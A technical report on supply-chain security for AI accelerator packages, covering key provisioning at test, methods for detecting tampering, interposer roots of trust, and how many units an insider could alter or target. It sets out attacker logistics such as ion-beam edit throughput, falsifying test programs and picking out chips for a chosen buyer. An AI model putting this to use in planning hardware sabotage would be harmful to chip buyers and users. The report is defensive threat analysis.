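1. At wafer test, the appliance issues three values for each die: a 256-bit authentication secret and two 128-bit codes, one to unlock testing and one to end it. The tester also records the die's identity number.
2. At final test, the tester unlocks the chip, tests it and loads its non-secret settings, including the keys for secure boot.
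3. The tester sends the test-exit code, which moves the chip into production and closes the test and debug interfaces.
4. The chip prepares the data for its certificates and signs it with a key derived from the authentication secret.
5. The appliance checks that signature, signs the certificates and returns them through the tester.

The appliance signs only for a device that holds an authentication secret from wafer test, so a worker at final test can't simply invent a chip and have the appliance certify it.

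*Device Provisioning* allows two ways to create the chip's own secrets. The chip can generate them from an on-die source of randomness and release only its public key. Or the appliance can generate them and encrypt them so that only that chip can read them, which engineers call wrapping. The tester then handles the secrets only in encrypted form, but they briefly exist unencrypted outside the chip, in the appliance.

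The appliance then sends each chip's certificate to an online registry, which also lists revoked certificates. Buyers can check their chips against the registry, and the chip maker can use it to audit the site. If an appliance has signed 10,050 certificates for 10,000 packages, the extra 50 need an explanation. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the chip's factory identity is also used to certify its start-up software and its owner's identity.

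Repair access could undo all this, so OpenTitan restricts it. The appliance encrypts each chip's repair code with a public key and keeps no copy, and the private key needed to decrypt the code stays in an offline HSM. Entering the repair state erases the owner's stored data. It also changes an input the chip uses to derive its keys, so the old keys can't be recreated.

### Caliptra and the buyer's own key

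Caliptra is a closer comparison for GPUs. It is an open-source root of trust that chip companies build into larger data-centre chips, and its intended uses include GPUs. Nvidia helped start the project, but the H100 uses Nvidia's own design.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification calls security during manufacturing "critical" but leaves testing and set-up at an OSAT outside its scope. It supplies tools and warnings, but each chip company has to secure its own test floor.

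Caliptra derives a chip's identity key from a random seed in its fuses. The seed can come from the chip's random-number generator, from an outside machine such as an HSM, or from a mixture of the two. If the chip mixes them properly, an insider who knows only the outside contribution can't work out the seed. The fuses hold the seed scrambled, and the key that unscrambles it is part of the hardware design shared by every chip of that class.

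CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* follows the same order as OpenTitan. The tester moves the chip from an open test state to a manufacturing state, where scan access is closed, and only then loads the seed. The chip produces a certificate request with a code that proves the request's origin, and an HSM checks the code before signing. Caliptra 1.0 lacked this protection, and CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a man-in-the-middle attacker could have substituted their own request for the chip's.

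The two projects differ on debugging after production. OpenTitan allows no temporary debug access because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Caliptra allows up to eight levels of access, each unlocked by a signature. The risk is that a chip in debug mode might still attest as a normal one. The security firm NCC Group (2023), which reviewed Caliptra, listed a requirement that certificates made in debug mode should not chain back to the manufacturer's signed identity.

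Caliptra's most useful protection against a dishonest factory is that the buyer can, after delivery, have the chip burn up to 32 bytes of new random data into its fuses. On the next reset, the chip combines this data with the factory seed to produce a new identity. Someone who stole the seed at the factory can't derive this identity.

During this enrolment, the buyer still has to be sure that the new identity comes from the chip on the bench. Someone who has stolen the seed could answer over the network and enrol a false identity. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to protect the enrolment against remote interference, record the new identity, and reject any other identity later certified with the factory key. One way to prevent remote interference would be to connect to the chip by a direct cable in a controlled room.

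A buyer can also certify the chips' identities itself. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, describe three arrangements. A company that makes chips for itself handles everything. A manufacturer that builds for one large customer can ship chips with a seed but no signed identity, and the customer certifies them on arrival. Chips for the open market arrive already certified by the manufacturer. A large cloud company might have enough influence to ask for chips it can certify itself, but someone who buys eight GPUs from a distributor would not.

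### What these designs leave open

The measures work best against theft of secrets and less well against false settings or false test results.

| Harm | What the published designs achieve | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A bad part passes | Little, beyond a record of results for each chip | Falsified results |
| Debug access stays open | Secrets can't load until it closes | Wrong settings written while it is open |
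| Someone copies a device key | The tester never sees the key in readable form | A weak random-number generator or a compromised appliance |
| A false device gets a certificate | The appliance checks the source of each request | Cooperation between the wafer-test and final-test sites |

OpenTitan's designers acknowledge that their process assumes the foundry and the OSAT don't work together to defeat the authentication check. The authentication secret passes through the wafer tester, so someone there might copy it and give it to a partner at final test, though a company that runs both tests wouldn't need a partner.

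The final-test settings also need checking. OpenTitan's *manuf testplan* lists a step in which the factory sets the fuses for most of the chip's countermeasures and hardware options. Secure-boot keys are now among these settings. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that loading them at manufacture lets the chip maker assign different keys to different products and replace old ones. But this flexibility makes the chip more dependent on the test site. An insider who replaced the genuine key would probably be caught at once, because the chip would reject the genuine software for the next step. An extra key alongside the genuine one would be harder to notice. To find it, the chip maker would have to compare the full fuse contents with the intended ones.

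The appliance is now the most valuable target in the building. It can sign only while it is running, and a thief can't steal a key that never leaves the hardware security module (HSM). But someone who controls the computer that sends requests to the HSM may be able to make it sign things it shouldn't. In OpenTitan's published system, the tester logs in to the appliance with a token for each product. A stronger check, in which the tester and the appliance both present certificates, is optional.

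None of these measures checks the rest of the package. An uncompromised appliance will certify a genuine GPU die even if the memory stack beside it is malicious or the package substrate contains a hidden component.

### NIST's judgements on testing and provisioning

In their trojan example, Rekhi and colleagues at NIST rule out provisioning as a stage where a trojan could be inserted, but write that testing "must be secured". In a second example, about theft of a locked design, they list provisioning as a threatened stage. The people who load the unlocking keys already have them, so they can access the design without an attack. Identity keys are exposed in the same way, because the paper's definition of provisioning covers loading cryptographic keys as well as logic-locking keys.

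Testing and provisioning are also hard to separate on a factory floor. In OpenTitan's process, the tester that checks a packaged chip then carries its certificate, often in the same session. A company that secured testing but ignored provisioning would be guarding the same machine and staff for only one of their two tasks.

### How many people and machines it takes

Tampering at final test needs fewer people and less equipment than most physical changes. The table is an estimate based on the tasks involved.

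| Change | People | Equipment | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile memory stack | A chip-design team and insiders at a memory maker | A memory fab | Different silicon |
| Narrowed interposer wire | A technician with knowledge of the power layout | A focused ion beam | Altered metal |
| Loosened test limit | One or two test engineers | The existing tester | None |
| Wrong fuse setting | One or two test engineers | The existing tester | Fuse contents |
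| Copied key, where the factory handles it in readable form | One administrator | The key-loading computer | None |
| Forged identity, under OpenTitan's process | Insiders at both test sites, or someone who controls the appliance | Two testers, or the appliance | None on genuine chips |

The difference in speed is just as large. The simulated attacker with an ion beam altered about one device an hour. By John's figures for system-level test, a machine with twelve sockets handles 144 to 480 parts an hour, excluding loading time. An insider who changed the test program would affect all of them with no extra work, and wouldn't have to smuggle anything into the building.

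Ordinary controls can raise the number of people needed to tamper with a chip at this stage. The chip's designer can sign the test program and have the tester verify the signature, require two people to approve each change, and keep its own copy of the logs. Hardware security modules (HSMs) can be set up so that several staff must be present to use the most sensitive keys. These controls cost far less than inspecting an interposer, but a customer can't tell from a finished GPU whether the factory used them.

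## Detecting tampering and designing packages that need less trust

An extra die, a rerouted wire or a changed resin leaves a physical trace, unlike a copied key. But no single instrument can examine every part of a finished package in enough detail to find all such changes.

### What each method can see

The simplest way to look inside a package is a flat X-ray image. It overlays everything between the source and the detector, and solder shows up most strongly. At an X-ray energy of 50 kiloelectronvolts, a C4 bump 100 µm tall absorbs about half the rays that enter it, while a copper wire 1 µm thick absorbs about 0.2%. Silicon is fainter still, so a thin hidden chip would show up mainly through its solder contacts. Xi and colleagues consider flat X-rays insufficient for multi-die packages.

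X-ray tomography combines images from many angles into a 3D model. Scans of a P100 in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* show the C4 bumps and substrate noticeably better at a resolution of 0.7 µm than at 1.28 µm. But even the sharper scan doesn't resolve the interposer's wiring under the microbumps.

Package size makes this worse. The 70 by 76 mm package that Hu and colleagues built measures 103 mm from corner to corner, so the X-ray source has to stay more than 50 mm from its centre for the package to turn. The image gets less sharp as the source moves away. Laminography avoids this problem by viewing a flat part at an angle. Craig and Asadi's *AI-Driven Non-Destructive Characterization for Advanced Packaging* describes a scanner that can scan either way, takes samples up to 300 mm across and resolves 0.5 µm in under 15 minutes. An image of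 a whole 300 mm sample at that resolution would be 600,000 points wide, so the 15 minutes almost certainly applies to a small region.

Commercial tomography machines typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). Synchrotrons, which are building-sized X-ray sources, have reached 4 nm. The team, mostly from NIST, built a laboratory instrument that resolves 75 to 80 nm, fine enough for any wire on an interposer. The instrument took just over ten hours to scan an area of about 25 by 10 µm, on a chip thinned to a few micrometres of wiring and 8.6 µm of silicon. Covering Hu and colleagues' 43 by 58 mm interposer would take about ten million such scans, or more than 11,000 years on one machine. Fonseca and colleagues think two hours per scan would have been enough, which would cut the total to about 2,300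 years.

X-rays can also harm the part. Xi and colleagues warn that X-rays can corrupt data in memory chips, a concern for a package with eight HBM stacks.

Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound, which reflects where two materials meet and especially strongly from a gap. It finds peeling layers and holes in underfill, so it is a natural way to check for altered resin. Scanning a centimetre-sized part takes minutes and shows details down to several micrometres. The sample must be in liquid, and the high frequencies that give the sharpest images penetrate only a short way.

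Terahertz imaging uses waves with frequencies between those of microwaves and infrared. They pass through plastics and respond to changes in material, but metal blocks them. At one terahertz the wavelength is 0.3 mm, far too long to resolve a wire. Terahertz signals also tend to be noisy and slow to collect. Craig and Asadi scanned a P100 and found that different frequencies brought out different structures, but they give no figures for how often the method would detect a changed material.

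A newer method maps the magnetic fields of electric currents. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) compared a faulty Apple A12 processor with a working one, both in a TSMC package from an iPhone. They passed 100 microamperes through each and traced the current with a diamond sensor. The current split between two paths in the working part but followed only one in the faulty part, leading to a crack in a small component. All the researchers work for the company that makes the instrument, but a tomography scan independently confirmed the crack.

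Magnetic imaging could in principle expose a hidden die through the current it draws, but only if the die is drawing current during the scan. The sensor is 4 mm square, so scanning one face of Hu and colleagues' package would require more than 330 sensor positions. Magnetic images also blur with distance, and in a CoWoS package the processor die, around 700 µm thick, lies between the sensor and the interposer. Bisgin and colleagues leave interposers and HBM stacks to future work.

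The remaining option is to open the package. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues used a narrow jet of oxygen plasma to remove the moulding compound from a P100. This exposed the dies and the strip of interposer between the GPU and the memory, without visible damage. The plasma couldn't reach the microbumps because the gap beneath the dies is too narrow for the gas. An analyst has to cut through the package or mill into it with an ion beam to see them.

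A cut shows only one plane, so one random cut across a 76 mm package would hit the hidden substrate part estimated earlier (0.38 by 0.18 mm) about 0.5% of the time at best. Removing the package layer by layer and photographing each layer is far more thorough. It is also the only method here that could reveal altered logic in a memory stack's controller die, because the altered die could still have the right outline, bumps and weight.

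| Method | Tampering it could reveal | Tampering it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat X-ray | Missing or extra bumps, a large hidden part | Changed interposer wires, a look-alike die |
| X-ray tomography | Smaller hidden parts, voids in vias, rerouted substrate traces | Wires under about 1 µm, changed logic |
| Acoustic microscopy | Gaps, peeling layers, poor underfill | Changed wires or logic |
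| Terahertz imaging | Changed resin near the surface | Fine wires, anything behind metal |
| Magnetic imaging | Current where there should be none | Parts that draw no current during the scan |
| Cutting or removing layers | Almost anything the analyst photographs | Anything outside the cut, and every other package |

### Defects, intent and the need for a reference

Factory inspection machines look for accidental defects, such as voids above a set size, missing bumps, solder that joins two contacts, cracks and misplaced dies. A competently made hidden component has none of these faults. An inspector might photograph it clearly and still pass the package, because the inspection program doesn't check whether the component should be there.

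The inspector needs a trustworthy reference to compare the image with. The best reference is the design file. Nvidia and TSMC have the design files for the interposer and substrate, and the memory maker has those for the HBM dies. A customer who buys finished GPUs normally has none of these files.

The usual alternative is a "golden sample", a unit known to be genuine. Xi and colleagues note that one is often difficult or impossible to obtain. They add that even with one, analysts comparing materials may not know whether a difference comes from tampering, noise or a slight change in magnification. If someone altered the mask for an interposer, every unit would contain the same change, so comparing units with each other would not reveal it. A reference from another plant would help only if that plant used its own masks.

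People who investigate failed chips face similar problems even when nobody has tampered with them. For *Failure Analysis in Transition*, Kottur, Takia and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 100 failure analysts and others in the chip industry. Asked which methods most need improvement, 72% chose non-destructive over destructive ones. Respondents rated better imaging of buried structures 8.18 out of 10 as a way to speed up their work, the highest score of any proposal. One reason to want non-destructive methods is that opening a package can smear the joints, shift the stresses or remove the evidence. An investigator who finds a cracked via after cutting into a package may struggle to prove that the crack was there before, let alone that somebody put it there.

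### Making packages that X-rays can read

Designers could also lay out a package so that a scanner can image it clearly. *Design Guidelines*, from the University of Florida, gives example rules in multiples of R, the finest detail the scanner resolves. Wires should have a pitch of at least 3R, bumps 50R and through-silicon vias 75R. These margins are needed because a defect is usually a fraction of the size of the part it affects.

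If R is 0.5 µm, the rule requires a wire pitch of at least 1.5 µm. The Xilinx silicon interposer's wires are 0.4 µm wide, which gives a pitch of 0.8 µm if the gaps are equally wide. To meet the rule, either the designer would have to nearly double the pitch and lose nearly half the wires in each layer, or the inspector would need a scanner that resolves about 0.27 µm. CoWoS-R, a polymer interposer, has lines and gaps of at least 2 µm, so it passes easily and is easier to check on this measure than the silicon one.

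The researchers then tested which design features most affect X-ray inspection. They modelled a small region of a CoWoS package with one defective microbump, simulated X-ray scans, and scored how well the bad bump stood out from the good ones. They varied the height and pitch of the microbumps, the density of the underfill and the thickness of the interposer. After about 40 simulations, roughly 15% of the possible combinations, they trained a machine-learning model to predict which designs a scanner could read. Microbump height had the most influence, followed by interposer thickness.

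The simulated scanner was limited to ten images per scan and a resolution of about 7 µm, to resemble one on a production line. By the 3R rule, it could only resolve wires at a pitch of 21 µm or more, so the results apply to bumps but have little bearing on interposer wiring. The study also examined an accidental defect, whereas an attacker who knew the scanner's resolution could choose a change too small for it to show.

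Making packages easier to inspect also has commercial drawbacks. Designers want smaller bumps and closer wires because they carry more data, and competitors can more easily copy a package that is easy to inspect.

### ChipletQuake: listening through the power supply

A trusted die could check its surroundings from inside the package, as an alternative to photographing the package from outside. In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) did this through the power network that the dies share.

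Some methods of detecting tampering rely on impedance, the ratio of the change in voltage to the change in current at a given frequency. Every piece of metal and every transistor connected to a power network adds a little capacitance or inductance, which alters the impedance. Even a transistor that is switched off does this, so a trojan doesn't have to be active to change the impedance.

The researchers used an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ VU37P, an FPGA with three programmable dies and HBM on an interposer. On one die they placed a grid of blocks (32 in the published layout). Each block contains a voltage sensor and a chain of inverters that acts as a load, drawing current in pulses. In the sensor, a signal travels along a line of delay elements, and the distance it covers in one clock tick depends on the supply voltage.

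A check works like this:

1. The trusted die receives a random choice of loads, sensors and frequencies.
2. The chosen loads draw current at each frequency in turn.
3. The sensors record how much the voltage moves.
4. A verifier compares the pattern with a signature recorded earlier for the same choice.

Because the choice changes each time, an attacker can't simply replay an old recording.

To decide whether two sets of measurements differ, the team used Welch's t-test:

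t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of measurements. They treated a value beyond ±4.5 as a real difference. With 500 measurements in each set and equal spread, this threshold corresponds to a shift in the average of 0.28 standard deviations.

In the interposer test, two designs differed only in how many of the wires between two dies they used, 129 or 133. The researchers could tell them apart after 1,000 measurements of each. With 500 measurements, they could also tell apart two layouts of the same circuit on the farthest die, and could distinguish an encryption circuit containing a trojan from a clean copy. The trojan, taken from a public collection, leaks the encryption key through its power use. Repeat measurements of the clean circuit stayed within the threshold.

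These are impressive results for a method that needs no extra hardware on an FPGA, but Monfared and colleagues imitated tampering by reprogramming the chip, without cutting, adding or moving any metal. The interposer had the same wires in both tests, but the two designs used different numbers of them. Using four more wires also means using the transistors that drive them, so part of the signal may have come from the dies.

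A bigger problem is that Monfared and colleagues assume the verifier already has signatures from an untampered system. If someone adds a die during packaging, a signature recorded afterwards includes that die. The manufacturer would have to record signatures on packages it trusts and compare other packages against them, but no two packages have exactly the same impedance. A threshold sensitive enough to detect a change of 0.28 standard deviations on one chip might flag every genuine chip in a batch. The paper doesn't report measurements across many chips, so it is much stronger evidence that the method can detect changes made after a trusted first measurement, such as tampering in transit, than that it can detect a die added during packaging.

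The method would also have trouble detecting the subtlest changes, such as a narrowed power wire that barely affects the voltage until it fails. A malicious memory stack would change more, but memory often has a separate power supply from the logic, and the team didn't alter the HBM.

Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, try to avoid needing an outside reference by comparing an interposer's wires with each other. Their design is for a reconfigurable interposer, which has switches that can change its routes, whereas CoWoS interposers have fixed wires. A signal travels down two supposedly identical routes at once, and a controller speeds up the slower route, one switch at a time, until its signal arrives first. The number of switches this takes should be similar for all pairs of routes, so a pair that needs many more may have a hidden tap or a detour. If someone slowed every route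 equally, no pair would stand out. The full scheme also still needs a first measurement in a trusted setting, and Tashdid and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### How many packages to test

Suppose a fraction p of packages is altered and an inspector picks n at random for a test that never fails. The chance of finding at least one altered package is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs

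n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Share altered | Packages to test | Value at $28,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $8.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $840 million |

The last column uses Teradyne's expected average price for a data-centre GPU in 2030. A large buyer might be willing to destroy 299 GPUs in testing, but is unlikely to destroy 30,000.

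Real tests miss some altered packages, and if a test catches only half of those it examines, the inspector has to test roughly twice as many packages. The formula also assumes a very large supply. If one package in a batch of 10,000 is altered, the inspector has to test 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of including it.

A non-destructive test makes large samples affordable but can produce false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 packages is altered, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three altered packages. A scan that wrongly flags one good package in 1,000 would add about 30 false alarms. That is manageable, because an analyst could open all of the roughly 33 suspects for less than $1 million. A false-alarm rate of 5% would instead produce about 1,500 suspects.

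Selecting samples at random matters as much as the number of samples. An insider who knows which trays will go to the laboratory can leave them alone, so choosing samples after the packages have left the plant is safer. A buyer worried about being singled out has to sample its own deliveries, since clean packages from other customers' orders are little evidence about its own.

### The active interposer as a root of trust

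If inspection can't establish that every die is free of tampering, a designer can try to limit the harm a compromised die could do. The root-of-trust proposals that Williams surveys do this by letting dies communicate only through an active interposer, whose circuits check what the dies send.

The transaction monitors described earlier drop any memory request that no rule permits. A die can't bypass them by posing as another die, because they identify the sender by the interposer port where the request arrived. Only a trusted processor, kept separate from the outside dies, can change the rules. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* reports that inspecting the data as well as the address delays each write by one clock cycle.

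The forging attack described earlier exploits coherence messages, which transaction monitors can't interpret. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* describes two types of coherence checker that fill this gap. One sits where each die connects to the interposer. It reads the sender, address and type of every message and looks up the die's rights in a table that divides memory into 64 regions. With two bits per die for each region, the table for eight dies takes 128 bytes. If a die requests write access to another die's region, the checker raises an alarm and the whole system halts.

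The second type of checker sits beside the memory controllers. When a controller is about to broadcast a change to every die, the checker withholds the message from dies that aren't allowed to access that memory region and sends the expected reply on their behalf. In the simulated spying attack, this kept the trojan from receiving any of the messages it needed.

The average performance loss of about 4% comes from a simulation of 64 processor cores running standard CPU benchmarks. Several programs hardly slowed down, but the speech-recognition program sphinx3 lost about 27%. Its data was missing from the core's local memory 68% of the time, and each miss sent messages through the checkers. Adding buffering to the network cut the average loss to about 2%. When two programs ran together, results ranged from 5% slower to 6% faster. The speedups occurred because the checkers removed messages that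 would have clogged the network.

A GPU that reads 70 gigabytes of weights at every step is more like sphinx3 than like the programs that barely slowed down. It also connects to its memory through direct wires, so there is no network to attach a checker to. The 4% figure therefore isn't a usable estimate for an AI accelerator.

Moving other functions into the interposer may offset some of the overhead of the security circuits. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* cites a design in which voltage regulators in the interposer cut the worst voltage drop by 73.7%, and total power fell by 3.2% despite the security circuits. These savings are relative to a passive design without security circuits, so they come from better power delivery and shorter wires rather than from the security checks.

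### Who has to be trusted instead

The main objection to these designs is that they move trust to whoever makes and mounts the interposer. Their designers agree. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), who developed the transaction monitor further, require trusted parties to design and make the interposer and to assemble the system. Their example customer is a government agency that buys processor dies on the open market and packages them itself in small numbers.

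The trade is good for that customer because a trusted fab can make the interposer with older technology, whose larger transistors are also easier to inspect before anything covers them. The gain is much smaller for an Nvidia GPU. TSMC makes both the processor and the interposer, so using the interposer to guard against a tampered processor would achieve little. If a domestic fab made the interposer and an OSAT mounted the dies, the OSAT could swap the interposer for a copy without the checks. To prevent this, the interposer would need its own identity key, with all the precautions that secure key loading involves.

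*Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) also assumes that the interposer is secure, because it has so little logic that it can be tested thoroughly. That reasoning holds better for logic than for wires. Factories may test only a few sample chains, and in the 2025 simulation an X-ray could miss a power wire that someone had narrowed to make it wear out early.

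The monitors also have limits when the interposer hasn't been tampered with. A malicious memory stack can read the data stored in it without making any forbidden requests, so memory encryption would protect better against theft. To detect false data, Williams describes storing error-checking codes in a separate, trusted memory die. This would catch random changes, but without a secret key, a malicious stack could still alter data in a way that leaves the check value the same.

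Another defence, proposed by Shayan and colleagues, is to run the same task on two dies from different suppliers and compare the answers. This would expose a trojan in one die unless the other had the same trojan. The dies must also come from different foundries and contain no circuits from a common designer. Nvidia couldn't do this with its own GPU dies. It could in principle store the same data in memory stacks from SK hynix and Micron, but that would halve the usable memory, and each stack could still leak its copy.

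### Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing divides a design so that no single factory sees all of it. In the original form, an advanced fab makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a trusted fab adds the upper wiring that completes the circuit. The advanced fab has only partly connected gates and can't easily tell which ones handle a key, so it doesn't know where a trojan would be useful.

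The split is simpler with an interposer. The fab makes complete dies, and the interposer holds the wiring between them. Williams explains that the fab then can't reconstruct the whole system or work out what each die does in it. If the interposer is active, the designer can also move some of the logic onto it.

Split manufacturing again requires trusting the interposer's maker, which sees the missing connections, and the assembler, which handles everything. It protects against the wafer fab, so on its own it does little against an attacker in packaging. It could help against a dishonest interposer maker that never receives the die layouts, or an on-substrate contractor that sees only the module's underside. The CoWoS supply chain already divides knowledge in these ways for commercial reasons.

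A GPU package also contains little to hide, because most of the design is inside one or two processor dies and the connections to HBM follow a published standard. An attacker can tell that the wires to a memory stack carry data without seeing the package design. Splitting the layers of the GPU die would conceal more, but Tashdid and colleagues note that depending on a trusted second fab limits production scale and reduces yield. Each extra company also adds a hand-off, with the risks described earlier.

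Craig and Asadi are developing an interposer that hides its final wiring from its manufacturer. It contains tiny mechanical switches, which someone sets after fabrication to complete the right connections. A stolen interposer doesn't work until somebody activates it. The prototype switches need 13 to 16 volts to close, compared with about 1 volt at a GPU's core, and the team had electrically tested very few of them.

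## Whether tampering could reach many chips or chosen ones

Someone who tampers with chips during packaging might want to alter a large share of the output, or only the units bound for one buyer. Mass tampering suits sabotage of a whole country's or industry's computing, and requires control of something that many units share, such as a mask. Targeted tampering suits spying on one company or damaging it, and gives everyone else fewer chances to find the change. For this, the attacker usually needs to be able to work on single units and to know where they are going.

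### Changing something many units share

An insider who alters a shared item does the work once, and the factory's own machines then repeat it.

| Shared item | Units it reaches | Where the common trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer mask | Every interposer printed with it | The mask and each interposer |
| Substrate layout | One supplier's output of that design | The data files and each substrate |
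| Mask for a memory controller die | Every stack with that die | The mask and each die |
| Test program | Every part tested with it | The program, and results that change on retesting |
| Batch of film or underfill | Whatever is on the line at the time | Leftover material and each package |

A change made to every package is easier to find. An inspector might have to sample tens of thousands of packages to find a rare change, but would need only one if every package contained it. Outsiders can get samples too, as TechInsights did with the B200. A teardown firm would probably notice an extra die but miss a rerouted wire, because it has no design file to compare with the package.

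The designer does have that file. Checking one mask against it covers every interposer printed with that mask and takes far less work than scanning packages.

Tampering with many chips can also be a way to attack a chosen target, if the change stays inactive everywhere else. The SolarWinds software attack, discovered in 2020, worked roughly this way. About 18,000 customers received an altered update, but the attackers exploited only a small fraction of them. Hardware that activates selectively needs transistors, so the change could be made in a memory controller die or an active bridge but not in a passive interposer. The hidden circuit would also need a way to detect that it had reached the target.

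Final test makes it easier to reach many chips and still choose among them. A tester can read a chip's identity before it writes the fuses, so an altered test program could treat a few listed chips differently and leave the rest alone. The tampering would then leave traces in the program but not in most of the chips.

### Editing units one at a time

The 2025 simulation of a CoWoS power network assumed an attacker who makes a few small edits to each device with an ion beam, at about one device an hour. Nobody timed a real edit. The researchers chose the rate to reflect the limits of a working supply chain and the need to stay hidden. It gives a simple estimate of the equipment needed:

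machines = wafers per month × packages per wafer × hours per edit ÷ hours per month

With 130,000 wafers a month, 15 packages per wafer and 720 hours in a month, editing everything would take about 2,700 machines running nonstop.

TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that give a range of 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC in 2026, which includes the wafer figure. The research group Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026 in *Methodology*, which explains how it estimates chip production.

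TSMC doesn't disclose the number of packages per wafer, but interposer sizes give a rough range. About 20 interposers the size of the one Hu and colleagues built (43 by 58 mm) fit on a wafer. Li (2026), in *Chips*, reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the reticle size. Only about ten square interposers that large fit on a wafer.

| Wafers a month | Packages per wafer | Packages a month | Ion-beam machines needed |
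|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 1,250 |
| 130,000 | 15 | 1,950,000 | 2,700 |
| 140,000 | 20 | 2,800,000 | 3,900 |

Editing every package would be impractical whichever figures are used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. In the middle case, editing only Nvidia's packages would therefore take about 1,600 machines, and editing 1% of all output would take 27.

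Tampering with a small number of chips is much easier. One machine could edit 1,000 units in about six weeks, or the 72 GPUs for a single rack in three days. But the units keep moving through the line. At 15 per wafer, 1,000 packages fill 67 wafers, and at 130,000 wafers a month, that many pass a given point in about 22 minutes. Epoch AI assumes that a chip ships about eight weeks after it enters packaging. Holding back 67 wafers for six weeks would nearly double that time, and someone would notice. The attacker would have to use about six machines to finish in a week, or take a few units at a time from many lots.

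The one-hour limit applies only to ion-beam edits. Swapping a memory stack adds almost no machine time, because the placement machine places a stack there anyway. The attacker is limited instead by the supply of hostile stacks. Putting one in each package would take 1,000 stacks for 1,000 packages, but millions a month for all production.

### When a chip gets a buyer

Google designs its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips mainly for their own data centres, so anyone on the packaging line who can identify the product also knows which company will own it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly Trainium2 volume rose from 210,000 to 335,000 during 2025, with a total of almost 1.1 million for the year. It projects about 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026.

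For these chips, mass tampering and targeted tampering are largely the same. A false mask for a Trainium interposer would reach many units, nearly all of them Amazon's, so an attacker could target Amazon without altering individual packages or looking up orders. But Google and Amazon both rent their chips to other companies, so an attacker targeting one AI developer still wouldn't know which units that developer would use.

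Nvidia sells the same GPU to many buyers, and a finished chip may be in stock for months before it is sold. In January 2026, Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of partly finished goods, valued at production cost. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025 included about 700,000 H200s, probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Epoch roughly estimates that factories completed 15% of these H200s in the first quarter of 2025. The people who packaged them would have had little chance of knowing which company would buy them.

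An attacker can sometimes tell from export rules which country a chip is meant for without knowing who will buy it. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, so an attacker could have targeted China by choosing that product. Even then, the chips might not have reached China. Epoch estimates that US restrictions in April 2025 stranded 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s.

Large customers order whole racks well in advance, and TSMC follows the progress of the data centres that will use its chips. Planners therefore know roughly how many chips a buyer will receive, but not necessarily which ones. The server maker may not assign specific chips to a buyer until it builds the machine. Someone at final test handles the chip closer to that point than someone on the chip-on-wafer line, who handles it about two months before it ships.

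### What tracking records reveal

Packaging companies don't publish how they track AI chips, but chip factories generally use similar systems. Wafers travel in lots, typically of 25. Software records each machine that handles a lot, and often the operator and the settings. The factory can also record which wafer each die came from and its position on that wafer, and a code on the finished package links it to its test results. An insider with access to these records could find a particular chip's tray and trace the chip's history.

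The records may not name the buyer. That name is in orders, shipping papers and warranty files, which sales and logistics staff handle. A targeted attack might therefore need one person with access to the part and another who knows its destination, or an intruder in both computer systems. The warning from Rekhi and colleagues about cooperating attackers applies here too, although the stages they consider don't include sales.

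A case from Taiwan suggests that employees can misuse buyer data. Focus Taiwan's *Former Avago Taiwan engineer indicted over alleged trade-secret leaks* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a former application and sales engineer of leaking client orders and material from executive meetings. An internal whistleblower prompted the investigation. Avago is part of Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, but nothing public indicates that the orders concerned AI chips or that anyone wanted them for tampering.

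A chip designer can make targeting harder by keeping customers' names out of factory records and assigning units at random after final test. How much this helps depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs to deliver. If the attacker wants a 95% chance that a particular buyer gets at least one, the sampling formula given earlier applies, with the buyer's share of the output in place of the share of altered packages. For a buyer with 10% of the output, the attacker needs to alter 29 units, which one ion-beam machine could edit in just over a day. For a buyer with 1%, the attacker needs to alter 299, so random assignment protects a small buyer much better than a large one.

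Only some attacks can succeed with a single altered chip. A spy might be able to use a chip with a copied identity key, but weakening an interposer wire in one chip would only break one GPU among thousands. An attacker who wanted to damage half of a buyer's chips, but couldn't tell which chips would go to that buyer, would need mass tampering that altered about half of all buyers' chips.

Tracking also helps the defender. A lot that spends an unexplained day in a laboratory leaves an entry or a gap in the log. If an analyst finds one altered package, they can use the records to find others that went through the same machine or were made with the same mask. An insider could hide this by editing the records, but that requires another kind of access.

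### How yield exposes tampering

CoWoS yields now exceed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), and a bad batch stands out when yields are that high. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, which is newer and more complex.

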